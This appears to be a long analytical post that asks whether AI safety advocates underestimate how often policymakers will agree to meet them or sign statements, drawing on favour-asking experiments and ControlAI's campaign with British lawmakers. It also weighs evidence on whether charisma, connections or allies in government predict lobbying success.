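The number of recruits looks manageable. Green-Lowe counted about 56 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a third of which is 19 people, and more than two million American adults are in the top 1% for charisma. But few of these people care about AI safety, and other employers want them too. An advocacy group would also have to recognise them in an interview. trevor offered no evidence that such recruits would succeed twice as often with officials.

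Without recruits, the argument can imply that the estimate is too high. Suppose current advocates succeed 20% of the time, and the community estimates 30% because it expects them to improve with practice. If success depends on a talent that practice cannot supply, the rate will stay at 20%. The community would then have underestimated the difficulty, as the other participant suspected.

In the same discussion, trevor also expected the community to overrate the value of outreach, because American interest in using AI for information warfare would move decisions into national security agencies that outsiders cannot easily reach. Advocates could therefore underestimate their chance of getting access while overestimating what it will achieve.

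### Asking strangers for favours

Experiments on everyday requests provide better evidence that people are too pessimistic. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake had participants predict how many strangers would agree to a favour, then go out and ask. The favours included lending a mobile phone, filling in a questionnaire and walking at least two blocks to show someone the way to the campus gym. According to Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn* (2008), participants thought they would have to ask 50% more people than they did. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity made the same mistake, and also underestimated the average donation by $17.

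Someone who expects to ask 15 people but needs to ask only ten has underestimated the success rate by a third. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, a 2016 review by Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, reports a larger error. Participants in this research had by then approached more than 14,000 strangers and had underestimated agreement by 48% on average. Taken literally, a person who expects 10% of strangers to agree should expect about 19%.

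The error appears in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and China, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*. Li and Liu (2025) report that the error is larger in individualistic cultures and about the same size for large and small favours. But most of these replications come from Bohns, Flynn and their co-authors, so they are weaker evidence than the number of strangers suggests.

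#### In person and by email

When people ask by email, their estimates are too high rather than too low. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire. Some students asked face to face and others sent an email with nearly the same wording. Both groups expected about half to agree. About seven in ten agreed in person, but only about one in 50 agreed by email.

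In another experiment, people agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar, and requesters then asked them to correct a document for free. Requesters again underestimated how many people would agree in person and overestimated how many would agree by email. Only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire, and about 35% of those agreed to the free task, which is roughly 7% of everyone emailed. Recipients also trusted people who asked in person much more than those who emailed, a difference the requesters had not predicted.

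A refusal also discourages people more than it should. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), 19 Stanford students each asked 15 passers-by to fill in a questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. The students predicted the response to the first request almost perfectly. But they expected only 18% of those who refused the questionnaire to take the letter, and 43% did.

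| Request | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person (Roghanizad and Bohns) | 51% | 72% |
| Questionnaire, by email (Roghanizad and Bohns) | 55% | 2% |
| Correcting a document, in person (Roghanizad and Bohns) | 63% | 78% |
| Correcting a document, by email, among those who had replied (Roghanizad and Bohns) | 59% | 35% |
| Questionnaire, in person (Newark and colleagues) | 34% | 33% |
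| Posting a letter after refusing the questionnaire (Newark and colleagues) | 18% | 43% |

The accurate prediction in the fifth row shows that people do not always expect too little, even in person. The 43% may exaggerate how much a refusal helps the next request. Nobody made the letter request on its own, and the passers-by were already walking towards the post office, so the letter may just have been an easier favour. Still, the students were clearly wrong to expect so little from people who had already refused.

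#### Can advocates expect the same from officials?

An advocate usually emails an office to request a meeting, then asks for support in the meeting. If advocates made the same errors as the students with the questionnaire, they would expect 55% of offices to accept a meeting and 51% of those to give support, or 28% overall. The actual rates would be 2% and 72%, or about 1.5% overall. Advocates would underestimate how often a meeting leads to support, but their overall estimate would still be almost 20 times too high.

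Real outreach has gone better than that. About 9% of British lawmakers met ControlAI, and cold emails worked better than García Martínez had expected, the opposite of the error in the experiment. Her persistence probably explains part of the difference. She reports that nobody was angry about the repeated emails and some thanked her. She also offered a 45-minute briefing, which saved members of the House of Commons work because they typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. But in the experiments by Camp and colleagues, the president of the college association emailed 96 legislators to ask for a tweet, and none of them posted one.

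An offer of this kind may also reduce the error when people ask in person. Bohns, Newark and Xu, in *For a dollar, would you…?*, found that people underestimate agreement less when they offer money in return. In one of their studies, participants asked strangers to deface a library book, either for nothing or for a dollar or a chocolate bar. The strangers were just as likely to agree without payment, but participants who could offer something predicted the result more accurately. Lobbyists who bring research, draft text or political support are proposing something closer to an exchange than a favour, so their estimates may be less pessimistic.

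The reason people agree matters even more. Flynn and Lake think requesters underestimate how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, suggest that requesters may instead underestimate how much others want to help. Under either explanation, advocates would get more signatures than they expect. But lawmakers who sign a statement mainly to avoid an awkward refusal will probably do little afterwards, while those who are glad to help may go on to make speeches and propose amendments. ControlAI could learn which explanation is closer to the truth by asking some lawmakers to sign during the meeting and others to reply a week later, when refusing is easier.

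Officials probably find it less awkward to refuse than students do, since turning down requests is part of their job. Signing a political statement is also riskier than posting a letter. The 48% figure is therefore a poor correction for an advocate's forecast. The experiments still give advocates a reason to ask for something specific, since Flynn and Lake's participants wrongly thought handing out a flyer would work better than asking outright.

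People underestimate their influence over others, even though they overestimate their control over much else, including lotteries. One explanation, discussed by Bohns and Flynn (2013) in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, is that people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. In experiments they cite, participants who had a great deal of control over an annoying timer thought they had much less. An advocate has considerable influence over whether a person in the room agrees to a small request, such as signing a petition, but very little over whether a legislature passes a law. If the explanation is right, the same advocate could underestimate how many people will sign and overestimate the chance that the law passes.

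Bohns and Flynn also expect people to make the opposite error, overestimating their influence, when they compare themselves with others. An advocate might underestimate how many lawmakers will sign and still overestimate how much better their group is than its rivals. A funder should therefore ask for a predicted number of signatures rather than a ranking against other groups.

### Fear of looking odd

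Before GPT-4, many people believed that raising extinction risk with officials would look odd. This belief was hard to correct because the people who held it avoided the conversations that could have proved them wrong. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

This can make a whole community too pessimistic even if its members start out right on average. Suppose 15% of lawmakers would sign a strong statement, and half the advocates guess 30% while the rest guess 2%, for an average of 16%. The optimists ask lawmakers and correct their guess to 15%, but the pessimists never ask and still believe 2%, so the average falls to 8.5%, about half the true rate. The fundraisers' optimism is consistent with this, because the people who start campaigns are mostly the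 ones who were willing to ask.

Seeking advice can strengthen the bias. One of the 10 to 20 people Akash consulted advised him against his trip. If each of 15 advisers has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one of them will is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%.

An advocate who lets any single objection stop them will usually not approach policymakers, even though nine in ten advisers would not object. Advocates should also count the advisers who approve, and ask those who object whether they have ever met a staffer. Akash reports that most people in AI governance had not.

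Experts can also underestimate how many of their colleagues share their concerns. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately reject a view but each believes that the others hold it. In a 1987 study by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, students read a deliberately confusing text and kept quiet for fear of embarrassment, but assumed that the others were quiet because they understood it. Experts who worry about extinction may likewise say nothing at a meeting and take their colleagues' silence for disagreement. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in AI policy. The joint submission that Segerie's think tank declined to sign may be an example of the caution that such misjudgments could produce. Its drafters left out specific dangers because they feared officials would dismiss it, so they could not find out whether that fear was justified.

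When García Martínez did raise extinction, she met plenty of doubt, but little of it concerned her sanity. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Others were defeatist, and asked how governments could control powerful AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Some lawmakers found it refreshing to hear about risks after so many visits from technology companies. The lack of ridicule is weak evidence, because lawmakers are polite to visitors.

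The earlier fear may still have been rational despite her success, because she could point to the famous signatories of the 2023 statement. An advocate in 2021 had no such list and might well have looked odd.

#### How much agreement is necessary?

Advocates can also be too pessimistic because they think officials must share all their views. In a forum discussion, someone who had spent about a year and a half in Washington reported that people there tended to put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.5% and 10%, while estimates of 30% or more were common on the forum. An advocate who thinks only people with estimates that high will act would find almost no allies in Washington. But a 2% risk of extinction could be reason enough to support safety testing, though it might not be enough to support a ban. The same commenter said that people with lower estimates give more weight to policies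 that would also be useful if no catastrophe occurred.

The commenter also knew 10 to 20 people who worked on AI policy in Washington, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government, and they seldom wrote on the forum. Another participant had gathered from well-known writers that nobody was working behind the scenes, and found the news encouraging. Outsiders who cannot see this work will also miss its successes. The commenter mentioned the restrictions on selling AI chips to China, though these also served military and economic goals and might have come anyway. However, the news is less encouraging than it seemed, because if more people have been working on AI policy for longer, the same few results imply a lower success rate per person.

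### The prediction that no lawmaker would sign

ControlAI's statement is the best-documented case of a pessimistic prediction that failed. García Martínez had heard that no lawmaker would sign it, but about a third of the first lawmakers she briefed did. ControlAI got about 23 signatures from 70 meetings, whereas a 5% chance of each lawmaker signing would have produced three or four on average.

García Martínez does not say who made the prediction or how many people shared it. Advocates also have more reason to repeat a gloomy prediction that failed than one that came true, so we can't tell from this case how often pessimists are wrong. Finding out would require collecting predictions before a campaign starts and scoring all of them. Signing was also easier than the prediction implied, because the statement reports other people's concern about extinction.

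Public opinion may have made lawmakers more willing to sign. In a British poll ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, 79% supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. García Martínez says the poll was generally well received in meetings. It gave lawmakers reason to reconsider if they had assumed voters would find AI regulation strange, even though agreeing with a pollster commits people to nothing and few vote on the issue.

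### Were the older sceptics wrong?

In an online discussion from around 2022, before ChatGPT, several people argued that trying to ban dangerous AI was close to hopeless. One suggested starting with a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, because that should be much easier. This person argued that the attempt would either provide experience or, if it failed, cure "foolish optimists" sooner.

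The optimists replied that governments often act when experts agree and few voters care. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and a planned subsidy for geothermal wells as examples. They also expected AI to be easier to regulate than finance. If building the most advanced systems cost over a billion dollars, there might be fewer than 20 companies to watch, and each would want the government to catch its rivals cheating.

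A more careful sceptic asked how the ban would work. If an office had to approve every program, the industry would fight the requirement and the office would struggle to find qualified staff. If officials only punished violations, companies could work in secret or move abroad. When the federal government refused to fund stem cell research, California paid for it instead.

Later events have treated these views differently.

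| Older view | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advocates cannot convince anyone that AI is dangerous | More than 125 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement |
| Nobody can write a ban in enough detail to be a law | Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament, but no regulator has had to apply it |
| The industry would fight regulation | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB-1047, but Anthropic endorsed SB-53 |
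| Policy is worth trying but unlikely to succeed | California and New York passed weakened laws, and no country has banned superintelligence |

The first view, which was wrong, was also the one most clearly about access and belief, where the experiments on favours suggest people will be too pessimistic. The last view has not been disproved, and no one has tested an answer to the sceptic's questions about secret work and companies moving abroad.

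Even a large error about access may change the final forecast very little. Suppose that in 2022 a sceptic gave a 5% chance that many lawmakers would publicly take the risk seriously, and a 2% chance of a ban if they did, making the overall chance 0.1%. Many lawmakers now do take it seriously, so if the 2% estimate was right, the overall chance is now 2%. That is 20 times the sceptic's original forecast, but a ban is still unlikely. The chance would be higher if the sceptic had also underestimated how likely governments are to pass a ban once lawmakers are worried, but signatures provide little evidence of that.

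The gain-of-function test also has a mixed result. Participants in the discussion pointed out that the United States stopped federal funding for some of this research for about three years and then dropped the policy, and that at least one prominent researcher kept his funding throughout. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous experiments, which shows that a government can act against the wishes of many scientists. But the order came after a pandemic that many of his supporters blamed on a laboratory, it did not stop privately funded research, and a later president can revoke it.

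## Does charisma predict success with policymakers?

The argument trevor made for recruiting people at the 99th percentile of charisma only works if charisma makes a large difference to officials. The 80,000 Hours advocacy guide is more moderate. It lists "charisma, social energy, and warmth" last among six useful skills and says readers need only some of them. ControlAI attributes its success to a process that new staff can learn, not to insider networks or rare talent.

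These claims are partly about different qualities. 80,000 Hours describes someone who makes small talk easily and enjoys meeting strangers. trevor's comparison with professional comedians is about a different quality, since a person can be very funny without being warm. ControlAI's evidence is mostly about experience, since the people who started its work with lawmakers had at most a few years in policy. Its record shows that advocates can win signatures without connections or much experience. But a beginner can be very charismatic, and ControlAI has not published any measurement of its staff's charisma, so its record doesn't show whether advocates can win signatures without charisma.

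### How researchers define and measure charisma

The sociologist Max Weber, who brought the word "charisma" into social science, used it for leaders who seemed to have a gift that ordinary people lacked. Psychologists now mostly study it as observable behaviour. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, in *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), define it as "symbolic leader influence rooted in emotional and ideological foundations", meaning that the leader moves people through shared values and feelings, without using rewards, threats or expert authority. Advocates only partly fit this definition. Officials are not their followers, and advocates often rely on expert authority, as García Martínez did when she showed lawmakers a list of famous signatories.

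The definition comes with 12 tactics. Nine are verbal: metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, rhetorical questions, moral conviction, putting the group's feelings into words, setting ambitious goals, and expressing confidence that people can reach them. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. An advocate who compares an untested AI model to an untested drug is using a metaphor.

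Researchers usually measure charisma by asking a leader's colleagues to fill in a questionnaire, most often the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, about how the leader behaves and comes across. They can also ask leaders about their own personalities, although some will flatter themselves, or train coders to look for the 12 tactics in a recorded speech.

Counting tactics is the most objective of these methods, but it still involves judgement. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti told their coders to count a tactic only if the speaker used it appropriately, because overuse puts people off. Their example is Phil Davison, who sought the Republican nomination for county treasurer in 2010. He used many of the tactics, but with so much emotion that news reports called his speech "crazed" and "berserk". Excluding such a speech makes sense, but deciding whether a tactic is appropriate is partly deciding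 whether it works, so the count is not completely independent of the speaker's success.

### Why ratings can be circular

In *Developing and validating the charismatic leadership tactics scale*, Maran (2024) argues that questionnaires almost always measure charisma by its effects, which confuses cause with effect. If a questionnaire counts leaders as charismatic when people admire and trust them, a finding that charismatic leaders win admiration and trust is true by definition.

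Charisma ratings are even more misleading when the raters already know who succeeded. Suppose 100 lobbyists each try to get an amendment adopted, 20 of them succeed, and charisma has no effect on the result. Afterwards, observers describe 60% of the winners as charismatic but only 20% of the losers, because success makes people look impressive. Of the 28 lobbyists they call charismatic, 12 (43%) succeeded, compared with 8 of the other 72 (11%), so charisma appears to have almost quadrupled the lobbyists' chances.

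Successful people in Washington may seem charismatic because of how policy organisations hire, rather than because policy work requires charisma. *The Ambivert Advantage* (Grant, 2013) cites research in which managers preferred extraverts for sales jobs, even though extraverts hardly sell more than other people. Policy organisations could likewise select for charisma without benefiting from it.

Circularity also weakens the most favourable evidence. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti cite five meta-analyses (analyses that combine the results of many studies) to show that charismatic leadership has strong effects. But in many of the underlying studies, the same employees rated both their leader's charisma and effectiveness. One of the five meta-analyses, by Timothy DeGroot and colleagues, found a much weaker relationship after allowing for this.

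### What happens when people learn the tactics

Experiments avoid much of the problem because researchers decide who receives training or hears a charismatic speech. In their first experiment, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company to immediate or later training, which consisted of a five-hour workshop and individual coaching. About ten colleagues rated each manager before the training and three months afterwards, without knowing who had taken part.

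After adjustment for the earlier ratings, the trained managers scored 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the others scored 2.87. The researchers put the effect at 0.47 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising with only 34 managers, but it means the result depends on the statistical model.

In the second experiment, 41 business students each gave a four-minute speech to imaginary staff about an unpopular decision, took 20 hours of training, and gave the speech again six weeks after the first. They went from using about three of the 12 tactics to about six. They also improved at ordinary communication, which the course didn't teach, so some of the progress probably came from practice. After subtracting that part, the researchers estimated the effect of the training at 0.75 standard deviations.

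This second estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the experiment had no control group and one coder scored all the first speeches while another scored all the second ones. If the second coder was more generous, the students would seem to have improved even if they hadn't. The two coders had agreed on 85% of their decisions in an earlier test, so a difference between them is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

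An audience of 135 other students, who did not know about the training, gave higher ratings to speakers who used more of the tactics. The tactics most affected how people ranked the speakers and least affected how much people trusted them. This is a little discouraging for advocates, who need officials to believe an unfamiliar claim more than they need to be seen as leaders.

Later research gives the training some support. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Klüser and colleagues in 2026, and records the result as mixed. Training again led people to use more of the tactics, and the tactics generally improved how others judged them, but not on every measure.

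The average effect of training in the two original experiments was 0.62 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 90th percentile of charisma to about the 97th. But people who are already charismatic may have less to learn, and colleagues' ratings of Swiss managers are a poor guide to percentiles of the whole population. Still, an advocacy group that wants more charisma could try training its current staff before searching for someone in the top 1%.

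### From better ratings to different behaviour

People can rate a speaker highly without changing their decisions. Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) tested whether charisma changes what people do in *Just Words?*. They hired temporary workers in Birmingham to stuff envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign, and 106 turned up. Before taking the materials home, each group heard a five-minute speech about the importance of the job. The same actor gave either a standard speech or a charismatic one with similar content. The standard speech had 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences, and the charismatic one had 44 in 48.

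| Condition | Envelopes completed per worker | Compared with the standard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speech, fixed pay | 231 | |
| Charismatic speech, fixed pay | 271 | +17% |
| Standard speech, fixed pay plus 12p for each envelope after the first 220 | 278 | +20% |

So a better speech worked about as well as a bonus. This is the best evidence that charisma can affect behaviour, because the workers put in real time and effort, and the result wasn't based on anyone's opinion of the speaker. But the study used only one actor and one pair of speeches, and the workers had already agreed to do the job. An advocate usually has to persuade officials that the job is worth doing at all, and a speech that makes willing people work harder might not persuade them.

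The researchers then ran three laboratory experiments in which people in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a common pool over ten rounds. Participants first watched a video of a speech encouraging them to contribute, except for one comparison group in the first experiment, which heard no speech. In all three experiments, those who saw a charismatic version contributed at least slightly more than those who saw a plainer one, but the size of the difference varied a lot. It was largest, about 19%, when people watched the video together. The researchers tentatively suggest that charisma works better when audience members can see one another listening.

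If that is right, charisma should help advocates less in a private meeting with one staffer, their most common task, than at a committee hearing or a reception. It may help even less in the email before the meeting, which can't convey voice or gestures. Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues cite an experiment by Kvaløy and others in which written motivational messages made people work harder at data entry only if they also received performance pay.

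### Speeches, faces and elections

Researchers have studied politicians more directly. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti report that the verbal tactics in Democratic and Republican presidential candidates' nomination speeches from 1916 to 2008 helped to predict who won, even after allowing for the state of the economy. But that period includes only 24 elections, and candidates seldom write their speeches alone. Good metaphors may reflect a talented speechwriter, or a well-run campaign that would have won anyway.

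Appearance also predicts election results. In 2005 Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of two rival candidates they did not recognise and asked which looked more competent. The candidate they chose had won in about 70% of the US Senate races in the study, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People needed only one second to choose. But looking competent is not the same as having charisma, and parties may give their most presentable candidates the seats they expect to win.

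Neither result is strong evidence about advocates. Many voters know little about the candidates beyond their faces and a few clips, but an official who talks to an advocate for half an hour learns whether the advocate can answer questions, and can check doubtful claims with a colleague or an expert. First impressions probably matter most for getting the meeting and least in the months after it.

### Extraverts in sales

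Salespeople are in some respects a better comparison for advocates than politicians are. They approach strangers, hear many refusals, and produce results that researchers can count. But they usually aren't selling an idea that could end the buyer's career. Researchers have also mostly studied salespeople's extraversion (how assertive and enthusiastic they are), which is only one part of charisma.

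Extraversion barely predicts sales performance. Grant cites an analysis of 35 studies of more than 3,800 salespeople, which found an average correlation of 0.07 between the two, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The result was not significantly different from 0.

Grant suspected that the correlation was low because both introverts and extraverts sell less than people in between. He surveyed employees of a call-centre company, then spent three months tracking the revenue of the 340 who replied. Those in the middle of the extraversion scale earned the company about $155 an hour, compared with $120 for introverts and $125 for extraverts. Grant suggests that very extraverted sellers talk too much, listen too little, and make customers wary of being influenced. An official who meets lobbyists every day could easily react the same way.

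The pattern is weaker than those averages suggest. The curve explained only 2% of the variation in revenue, and the confidence intervals for the three groups overlap. The sellers were about 20 years old on average and had held the job for about six months. The questionnaire also can't test trevor's claim about extremes, because its highest possible score was only 1.6 standard deviations above the sellers' average. That is roughly the 95th percentile of a bell curve, so the questionnaire could not distinguish the 95th percentile from the 99th.

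### Can a leader have too much charisma?

Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues (2018), in *The double-edged sword of leader charisma*, found a similar curve for charisma itself. In one of their studies, 306 business leaders completed a personality test and 4,345 superiors, peers and subordinates rated their effectiveness. These ratings rose with charisma up to about the 60th percentile of working adults and then declined, but the most charismatic leaders rated themselves as the most effective. The researchers summarise their work for a general audience in Hogan Assessments' *Too Much Charisma Can Make Leaders Look Less Effective* (2017).

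One possible reason comes from a further study of 287 leaders, whose colleagues said that the highly charismatic ones thought more about strategy but neglected day-to-day work, such as carrying out their plans methodically. Charisma had no significant relationship with how forceful or supportive the leaders were with other people. If advocates are similar, a very charismatic one might do well in a meeting but fail to send the draft amendment afterwards. ControlAI's work depends heavily on such follow-up. García Martínez, for example, kept writing to lawmakers who had not replied.

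There are good reasons not to apply the 60th percentile directly to advocates. The personality test defines charismatic people as bold, colourful, mischievous (ready to test limits) and imaginative, which is closer to flamboyance than to the warmth 80,000 Hours recommends. Hogan Assessments sells the test, and the effectiveness scores are again opinions. Vergauwe and her colleagues also say that more charisma might always be better in less stressful situations. Their results are evidence against assuming that the most charismatic candidate must be the best hire, but they don't show how much charisma is ideal for an advocate.

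### Why charisma could matter more than it seems to

Even a perfect study of working lobbyists might find only a weak relationship between charisma and success. Employers may have turned away most people with little charisma, so the remaining lobbyists would be fairly similar in that respect. A correlation shrinks when the people studied differ less, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. In professional basketball, for example, height is a poor predictor of which player is better because nearly everyone is tall.

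The standard formula is

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²),

where r is the correlation in the whole population, r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the selected group's standard deviation of charisma divided by the population's. If the correlation is 0.4 among everyone and selection halves the spread, then

r′ = 0.5 × 0.4 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.21.

The formula assumes that success rises linearly with charisma and that employers selected directly on charisma. If charisma follows a bell curve, hiring only from the top quarter cuts its spread among those hired roughly in half.

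| Whom employers hire | If the correlation among everyone is 0.4 | If the correlation among everyone is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Only the top half for charisma | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Only the top quarter | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Only the top tenth | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Selection on several qualities at once can distort the result further. Suppose an advocacy group hires people who have either great charisma or great expertise. Its less charismatic employees will mostly be experts, and if expertise also helps with policymakers, they may do as well as their more charismatic colleagues. Someone who looked only at the staff could conclude that charisma makes no difference, even though more of it would help any of them.

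Range restriction could therefore explain why charming lobbyists don't seem to win more often than dull ones, but it can't explain every weak correlation. For a true correlation of 0.4 to shrink to the 0.07 found in the sales studies, salespeople would have to vary only about a sixth as much in extraversion as everyone else. Grant's sellers scored from 1.5 to 7 on a 1-to-7 scale, and he concluded that restriction was not a major limitation in his study. Even if selection had halved the spread, the true correlation would be only about 0.14.

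### The 90th percentile against the 99th

The step from the 90th to the 99th percentile sounds enormous, because it means going from one person in ten to one in a hundred. In standard deviations it is more modest. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average and the 99th is 2.33, a difference of 1.05. The expected gain in performance is the correlation multiplied by that difference. With a correlation of 0.2, it is

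0.2 × 1.05 = 0.21 standard deviations of performance.

How much that matters depends on what an advocate can do with it. The table below assumes that advocates at the 90th percentile for charisma succeed in 30% of their meetings. In this model, a meeting succeeds when a score on a bell curve, partly determined by charisma, passes a fixed bar. The last column shows what would happen if people at the 99th percentile replaced a third of the advocates.

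| Correlation of charisma with success | Gain in standard deviations | Success rate at the 99th percentile | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 33% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 38% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 47% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 60% | 40% |

trevor's guess that such recruits could raise the success rate from 30% to 40% would therefore require a correlation of about 0.6, if they replaced a third of the advocates. That would be extraordinarily high for a personality trait and the result of a single meeting, which also depends on the official's mood, party and schedule. With a correlation of 0.2, the overall rate would rise by about three points. The group would do nearly as well by replacing everyone at the 99th percentile with people at the 90th and finding some other way to win three more meetings in a hundred.

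The figures for individual recruits are more encouraging. Someone who succeeds in 38% of meetings instead of 30% wins eight more supporters for every hundred officials they meet, which could justify a much higher salary. An advocacy group choosing between two otherwise equal candidates should prefer the more charismatic one, if it can tell which one that is. Most groups probably do this already, because job interviews test charm.

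### What the extreme claim needs

All these calculations assume that each extra bit of charisma helps by about the same amount. trevor could still be right if there were a threshold, with officials ignoring everyone except the most charismatic people. Suppose advocates above the 99th percentile succeeded in 60% of meetings and everyone else succeeded in 10%. The correlation between charisma and success in the whole population would be only about 0.04, because so few people are above the threshold. A weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out a threshold, and most studies are too small to detect one, since a typical sample of 340 people contains three or four from the top 1%.

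ControlAI's results are better evidence on this point than the studies of salespeople and managers. Its advisers won signatures in almost half of their British meetings. If only people in the top 1% could do that, ControlAI would have had to hire several of them in a row, which would be surprising for a group that says it doesn't depend on rare talent. A threshold might still exist later in the process. Nobody at ControlAI has yet persuaded a government to support a ban, and doing so might take a kind of person the group has not hired, though there is no evidence that it does.

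Extreme charisma could also matter if advocates competed in a contest with only one winner. Suppose 100 advocates competed for a minister's only free half-hour, and the best performer got it. If the correlation between charisma and performance were 0.2, an advocate at the 99th percentile of charisma would win about 2.7% of the time and one at the 90th about 1.7%. If it were 0.6, the chances would be about 11% and 2.5%. A contest makes a small advantage more valuable, but the extreme claim still holds only if charisma is a large part of performance.

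Some policy work resembles a contest, such as seeking a top White House job or a place on a minister's personal staff. Advocates collecting lawmakers' signatures for an AI statement are not in a contest of this kind, because one lawmaker's signature doesn't stop others from signing. Parliamentary time is scarce, but the competition for it is mainly between issues, so a minister may give time to housing even if its advocates are no more charismatic than those for AI safety.

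Advocacy groups could test this themselves, but they would need large samples. They could film new advocates giving a short briefing, have strangers rate the recordings before the first real meeting, and later compare the ratings with the results. To detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably, they would need about 190 advocates, more than three times as many as Green-Lowe counted in US AI governance. They could also train advocates in the 12 tactics and randomly choose the meetings in which they use them. If the tactics raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, they would need about 1,100 meetings to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, whereas ControlAI had briefed just over 400 lawmakers in four countries by August 2026.

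## What predicts success besides personality?

Even if charisma correlated at 0.4 with success, which is far higher than the sales research suggests, it would explain only 16% (0.4²) of the variation in advocates' results. Luck explains some of the rest. Researchers have also studied lobbyists' connections, allies, donations and previous jobs. Most of their evidence comes from established lobbies in Washington, and much of it concerns fees or meetings, because those are easier to count than policy changes.

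### Connections

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines why former congressional staffers do so well as lobbyists. Between 1998 and 2008, former staffers at American lobbying firms brought in an average of about $350,000 each a year, twice as much as lobbyists who had never worked for the federal government. The averages don't show whether this gap comes from connections, as many people in Washington believe, or from government attracting able people and teaching them how policy is made, as lobbyists themselves often say.

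The researchers separated the effect of connections from that of ability and experience by looking at lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists lost a connection to someone in power but were just as able and experienced as before. Their revenue fell by 24% on average.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared each lobbyist's revenue with the same person's revenue in other periods. They also compared the change with that of lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. This kept them from mistaking a bad year for all Republican lobbyists for the effect of losing one Republican senator. The 88 lobbyists whose former senator left office had shown no clear decline in revenue beforehand, and three years later their revenue was still about 20% lower.

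The lobbyists' loss depended on the politician's power. It was 36% when a senator had sat on the Finance Committee, and 35% when a House member had sat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Lobbyists lost nothing measurable when the politician had sat on none of the main budget committees.

A 24% loss on $350,000 is $84,000, or nearly half of the gap between former staffers and lobbyists with no government background. One connection may therefore explain much of the gap. This comparison is rough because many of the former staffers had worked for House members, whose departure had no clear effect on average. Lobbyists whose senator left office also kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that presumably came from skill, and some from other contacts they had made in Congress, whom the researchers did not count.

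Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared lobbyists' connections with their expertise. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them to their new subjects. The lobbyists' work overlapped with those subjects between 17% and 77% more than usual, depending on the comparison. If clients hired a lobbyist for knowledge of health care, that lobbyist should have stayed with health care when a friendly politician moved to a defence committee. Ability can't easily explain the result either, because some of the comparisons were between politicians whom the same lobbyist did and did not know.

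Clients also paid 8–10% more for work by a team with a relevant connection, and 3–5% more if the team included a relevant specialist. This is weaker evidence than the result about committee changes, because able lobbyists may both charge more and make more connections. The lower premium for specialists doesn't mean that deep knowledge is useless, because a specialist here is just someone who works on few subjects, and a well-connected generalist can bring a scientist to the meeting.

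Expertise seemed to help lobbyists reach the other party. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 17% of the generalists belonged to the opposing party, compared with 26% of the specialists. Technical knowledge may therefore help AI safety advocates reach officials who distrust their politics.

Both studies measure what clients pay, and clients can overpay. ControlAI started without any connections and still won its signatures, but connections may matter more once a bill needs time on a busy committee.

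Advocates who depend on one official should also allow for that person's departure. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing while its champion is in office and a 4% chance otherwise, and there is a 25% chance that the champion leaves early. The overall chance is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 4% = 8.5%.

### Allies in government

Having senior officials as allies predicts success much better than money does. In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014) reexamined the 98 Washington issues that Baumgartner and colleagues had followed. The side with more high-level officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won 50% of the time (47% in another count from the same project).

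Officials counted as allies only if other participants saw them as leading advocates on the issue. Signing a letter or putting out one press release was not enough. By that standard, few of the lawmakers who have signed ControlAI's statement would count.

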